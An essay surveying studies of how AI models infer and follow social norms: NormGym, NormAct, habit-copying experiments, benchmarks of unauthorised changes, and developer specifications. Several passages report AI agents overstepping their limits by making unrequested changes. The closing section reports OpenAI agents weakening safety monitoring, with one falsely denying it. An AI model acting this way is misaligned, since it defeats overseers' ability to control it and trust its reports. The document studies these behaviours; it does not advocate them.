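Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested models on familiar norms. They combined 37 everyday acts with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked models to estimate the average rating, and compared their errors with how far each person's ratings were from the average. People could only answer in whole numbers, so the table gives the models' results with their estimates rounded to whole numbers.

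| Model | Average error, in points | Share of people who were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

The models had an easier task than the people, who gave their own ratings rather than predicting the average. If half of all raters give an act a 2 and the other half an 8, the average is 5, so every rater is three points off, while a model that answers 5 makes no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be. That is often true, but the landlords who misjudged what other landlords would accept show that a person's own view can differ from the group's. The researchers themselves suggest asking people to predict the average too. Until someone does, we know that models predict the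 American average very well, but not whether they predict it better than Americans do.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Raters gave mumbling at the movies an average of 4.0, but all four models put it between 1 and 2. Mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema, even though it sounds rude in general. Three of the four models scored reading in church far too low, perhaps because "reading" suggests a novel, whereas the raters were probably thinking of hymns and scripture. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than the raters did, which may reflect how often it happens in fiction.

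Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between each pair of models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Some of this arises because every model is scored against the same imprecise average of 40 raters, but by a rough calculation that accounts for a correlation of only about 0.1. So if one model misjudges a scenario, asking a second model is less of a safeguard than it seems.

### Whose norms the models know

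A model that predicts Americans' answers well may do worse with people elsewhere. Atari and colleagues reported in 2023 that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers to a survey of values resembled those of its people (r = −0.70). In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that the default answers of five versions of GPT were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they told the later versions to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to local ones for 71% to 81% of countries. Some of the skew therefore came from the models' defaults rather than from a lack of information about other countries' values.

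Both studies tested models that are now old, and both asked about values, which differ a great deal between societies. Models may do better on everyday norms, which were similar enough across the 90 societies Eriksson and colleagues surveyed that a model using American ratings everywhere would get much of the ranking right. It would still misjudge how strict people are and miss local norms that such a survey can't cover. Telling the model which country a person is from should help, but people don't usually mention where they grew up when they make an everyday request.

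### Learning a norm that nobody has written down

Normative competence is the ability to infer from behaviour and sanctions which norms a group enforces, and to adjust to them. Testing a language model for it requires norms that can't have appeared in the model's training text.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts models into a simulated café drawn as a grid. The model plays a newcomer with an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, among five to nine other customers. Everyone in the café is subject to a hidden norm, drawn from a set of 50 arbitrary ones, such as leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a zigzag, or sitting in an area that depends on shirt colour. Customers can break the norm, but a red cross marks anyone who does. At least one other customer doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can see some breaches.

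The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step it chooses a move and writes down its current guess at the norm. Li and colleagues then hold its last guess fixed and test the newcomer in six new episodes, three in the same café and three in another place, such as a library or a bank. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm. A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes its errand without breaking the norm. The table gives the percentage of café tests that were joint successes.

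| Who played the newcomer | Where one may go | How or when to move | How to queue | Who gets which space | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |

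These models had little trouble with the errands themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was discovering the norms, and it rarely broke one it knew. Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar places (51.3%) as in the café, so what it learned wasn't specific to one layout. Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the top scores may already be out of date.

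The last row counts only the best human attempt at each norm, so it doesn't show that people are much better at this. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed 88% of the time. Li and colleagues wanted to show that the tasks could be solved, which they did. How an average person would compare with Opus 5 is unknown.

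### Learning from their own mistakes

The models' beliefs improved mostly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses. They learned most from their own breaches, less from other customers' breaches, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

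In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that customers must keep more than six squares away from anyone in a different group. Over the next 56 steps, other customers made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none received a red cross. The model revised the rule only when it was penalised for a move of its own. Every breach in this café brings a sanction, so one of those 173 moves should have been enough to show that the rule was wrong.

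The models' memory and prompts may explain part of the pattern. The models had a record of the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps on which they had been sanctioned. The prompt also included a written notice when a model had just broken the norm, whereas other customers' red crosses appeared only in the picture. A model that reads pictures poorly, or that needs more than ten steps to see a pattern, would therefore learn mostly from its own mistakes even if it had no bias toward them. People saw the same display but could remember the whole session.

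Memory doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.6 Sol kept its belief, though. The 173 moves average about three per step, so the picture it saw nearly always contained new evidence against that belief. A cleaner experiment would give the model a complete written log of what everyone did and who was sanctioned. Li and colleagues did include the full history when they trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to pick the right norm from a list. Its accuracy on norms it hadn't trained on rose from 17% to 47%. But when they put the trained model back in the café, it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others. Because the model is so small, this result is weak evidence about the largest models.

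Even successful models inferred norms that didn't exist. When Li and colleagues split Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% were spurious and another 29% only restated the task. In one café, it correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left, but it also inferred a required exit route and areas to avoid that weren't part of the norm. The newcomer in the apple-gathering simulation similarly inferred many norms that nobody followed. Extra rules barely affect the score in a test that counts breaches, but enough of them would make it hard to get a coffee.

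The researchers also trained much simpler programs using only rewards and penalties, for a million steps per norm. Without penalties, one of these programs completed every errand in the café. With penalties for breaking norms and for collisions, it completed about a tenth of them. It stood still, a reliable way to avoid penalties, on more than half of its steps and throughout a fifth of the tests.

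### Copying habits along with the norm

A newcomer also has to separate what a group enforces from what its members happen to do. Wynn and colleagues tested this with a debate among models. Two members of an established group answer difficult exam questions and share their reasoning with a newcomer only if its messages follow the group's norm, such as including a lightning symbol in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

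A newcomer that only kept a record of earlier debates rarely picked up the norm, even when the newcomer was Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a "normative module", in which a second model studies the transcripts and edits the newcomer's message before it is sent. This helped a good deal, but results depended heavily on the norm. Adding a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word exactly twice was hard because the module had to track the entire message.

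Next, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these habits too, and the better a module followed the norm, the more of them it tended to copy. One module that should have learned only to include a lightning symbol wrote that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside, since the copied habits will include the norm. The researchers therefore added a downside. They limited the newcomer to 200 words, told both it and the module about the limit, and gave members long-winded habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Preschoolers copy useless steps less when copying has a downside, but the modules kept copying, which left the newcomer too few words for the norm or the answer. With the best model running the module, the newcomer's accuracy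 and compliance both fell by more than half.

The models were small, which limits what these results show. The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, and the modules ran on GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B. Two of the four kinds of module also never saw the newcomer's rejected messages. They studied only the members' conversations, so they could tell a norm from a habit only by whether every member followed it. The two kinds that used the group's reactions copied fewer habits, but still copied many.

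GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, did better on a similar test in the simulated café. Li and colleagues took eight norms the model had mastered and gave all the other customers an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms. Its performance dropped on the two that banned a particular door, and in one of those cases it mistook the pauses for a rule about who goes first. Model size may explain the difference between the two studies, but so may how precisely the sanctions identified the mistake. In the café, a red cross appears right after one move by one customer, whereas in the other study "no response" follows a message of up to 200 words, any of which could have been the cause.

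### Limits that an instruction leaves out

The newcomers in both studies knew that they had to find a norm or at least win the group's cooperation. Someone who sends a colleague for coffee doesn't mention that there are norms to follow. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow familiar norms when an instruction mentions only the goal. In each of 550 simulated scenes, the model sees what a robot would see and plans the robot's actions. The robot might have to cross a road near a pedestrian crossing or fetch an object that belongs to someone. It can always reach the goal with or without breaking the norm.

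GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. Zhao and colleagues then gave the models various kinds of help. The table shows the percentages for Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the model received besides the picture and the goal | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
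| A broad category, such as "traffic rules" | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

General norms hardly helped, but the words "traffic rules" doubled compliance without stating a rule. The model had evidently already learned many of these norms but had not applied them. The autistic adolescents in Callenmark's study showed a similar gap between knowing a norm and thinking of it.

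A description of the facts worked almost as well as the rule. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the hard part is spotting what matters in the picture. That seems right, but the description also hinted at what mattered, because a person had chosen which facts to include. Someone who is told, just before getting into a lift, that an elderly woman is waiting behind him will assume he was told for a reason. A fairer test would mix the relevant facts with a dozen irrelevant ones.

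Even when given the rule, the models broke it in more than a third of trials, but the kinds of failure changed. Across the three models, failure to identify the norm fell from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%, while cases in which a model sacrificed either the goal or the norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, used a simulated phone to test whether models meet unstated requirements. In one example, a user asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space, and expects it to spare current projects and files with no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had failed it, so the results don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use. To pass a scenario, a model also had to meet every requirement, and most scenarios have three to five. A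 model that met each of four independent requirements about 83% of the time would pass about 48% of such scenarios.

### Doing too little and doing too much

Some of the norms in NormAct require extra work, such as a robot washing a dish it has used or putting back a shared object it has borrowed. In 300 trials without a hint, the three models never did either. But training models to do more than they are asked can also go wrong, as office software shows.

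*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted any change the user had not authorised, apart from minor bookkeeping. For example, if the user asked for a reply to a customer's email, adding a comment to the related ticket counted as unauthorised. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs overall, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these runs would pass a test that checks only whether the model did what the user wanted.

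Most of the problems came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the model to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan, but there are two with the same subject line. On tasks like this, models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, whereas they made unauthorised changes 8.4% of the time on the other tasks. Their instructions had explicitly told them to ask when a request was ambiguous, so either they didn't notice the ambiguity or they guessed anyway. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) applies a similar test to software operations, with instructions that leave open what the agent should change and how far it should go.

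People don't entirely agree on where the boundary lies. Many bosses would be pleased if an assistant updated the ticket. When three people who had no part in writing *Task Success Is Not Enough* checked a sample of its verdicts, a clear majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of 78 changes, but they reached no majority on some others. They thought a question was necessary in only 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous tasks.

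Washing the dish and updating the ticket are both unrequested acts that help to leave things in order. One benchmark penalizes a model for not washing the dish, while the other penalizes it for updating the ticket. A model that did only what it was told would score well on the office tasks and badly on the kitchen tasks, and a model that readily did extra work would do the reverse. Both tests are reasonable, because almost nobody minds a clean dish, while a stray comment on a ticket can mislead a colleague. But no general level of helpfulness will do well on both, so the model has to know what people mind in each setting.

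The obvious remedy is for the model to ask first. In a follow-up with three models, an instruction to confirm before acting cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the models finished by 13 to 17 percentage points. For a model that oversteps on 15 tasks in 100, that might mean nine fewer breaches and 15 more unfinished tasks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a breach does. It probably is worthwhile for an email to a client, but probably not for an entry in the user's own calendar.

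### What developers ask of their models

Developers have tried to write down how models should treat unstated limits. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the version in force at the end of 2025, models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. For long tasks, the Model Spec calls for an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals a model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must stop and ask. Models should also take particular care over effects that are hard to reverse.

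Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that users wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping a program in the language it is already written in. It also rules out high-stakes actions that the people Claude works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

"Would prohibit if asked" is a better closure principle for errands than natural liberty or residual prohibition. It permits the model to greet a friend on the stairs and forbids it to take the stranger's coffee. But the model has to predict the answer to a question nobody has asked, which is the difficulty Wittgenstein raised with the game of dice. An agreed scope will be incomplete for the same reasons that contracts are. A model can learn from the documents which question to ask itself, but to answer it,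 the model also needs to know facts about the situation, such as whose mug is whose.

### Rules, principles and reasons

In its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set. One argument is that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. A model that must always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people.

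The evidence on how giving a reason for a rule affects language models is indirect. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised sensibly from it to many kinds of behaviour it didn't mention, although a longer list of specific principles gave finer control over particular harms. The experiment compared general instructions with specific ones, but did not test the same rule with and without a reason.

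A more recent comparison, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a game in which a pedestrian and a driver approach a crossing. Each wants to go first. Players lose points for changing speed, and both lose heavily if they collide. The researchers drew three principles from 3,456 rounds between people. Good partners make it clear early who will go first, one claims priority while the other gives way, and both recognise who has the advantage.

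Yang and colleagues put these three principles into the prompts of five models and tested the models' choices against recorded human play. They also tried simpler instructions. Telling models to avoid collisions above all made them so cautious that they seldom went first, and telling them to work out the other player's intentions did not generally make them safer. The three principles helped all five models. In live games against people, a smaller program trained on this approach scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy and 43% more than people had scored with one another.

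A few principles about what both sides need can work better than a single overriding rule. But the researchers first found the right principles by analysing thousands of rounds of the same game, and few workplaces could supply such data. The prompts also differed in much more than whether they gave reasons. A direct test would train two copies of a model on identical rules, explain the rules to only one of them, and then test both on cases the wording doesn't fit, such as the urgent boxes and the vase that nobody cares about. A model trained on the reason for avoiding vases has a better chance of treating this one as unimportant.

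### Treating an instruction as permission

OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in October 2026. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a benign form of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The agents may not have known that the monitoring was off limits. They may have known it in general but not thought of it while working on the task, like the models that never washed the dish. Or they may have thought of it but given it less weight than finishing the job, like the child who understands her mother but piles the toys on the bed. The false denial seems to favour this last possibility, since people usually deny what they expect others to condemn, but it is weak evidence because language models also give false accounts of their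 actions by mistake.

OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the same tasks with small changes. If an agent, when asked beforehand, answers that the instruction doesn't cover the monitoring, ignorance of the limit isn't the explanation. If a one-line reminder stops the behaviour, the agent had probably stopped taking the limit into account. If the agent restates the reminder correctly and weakens the monitoring anyway, a clearer instruction is unlikely to help.
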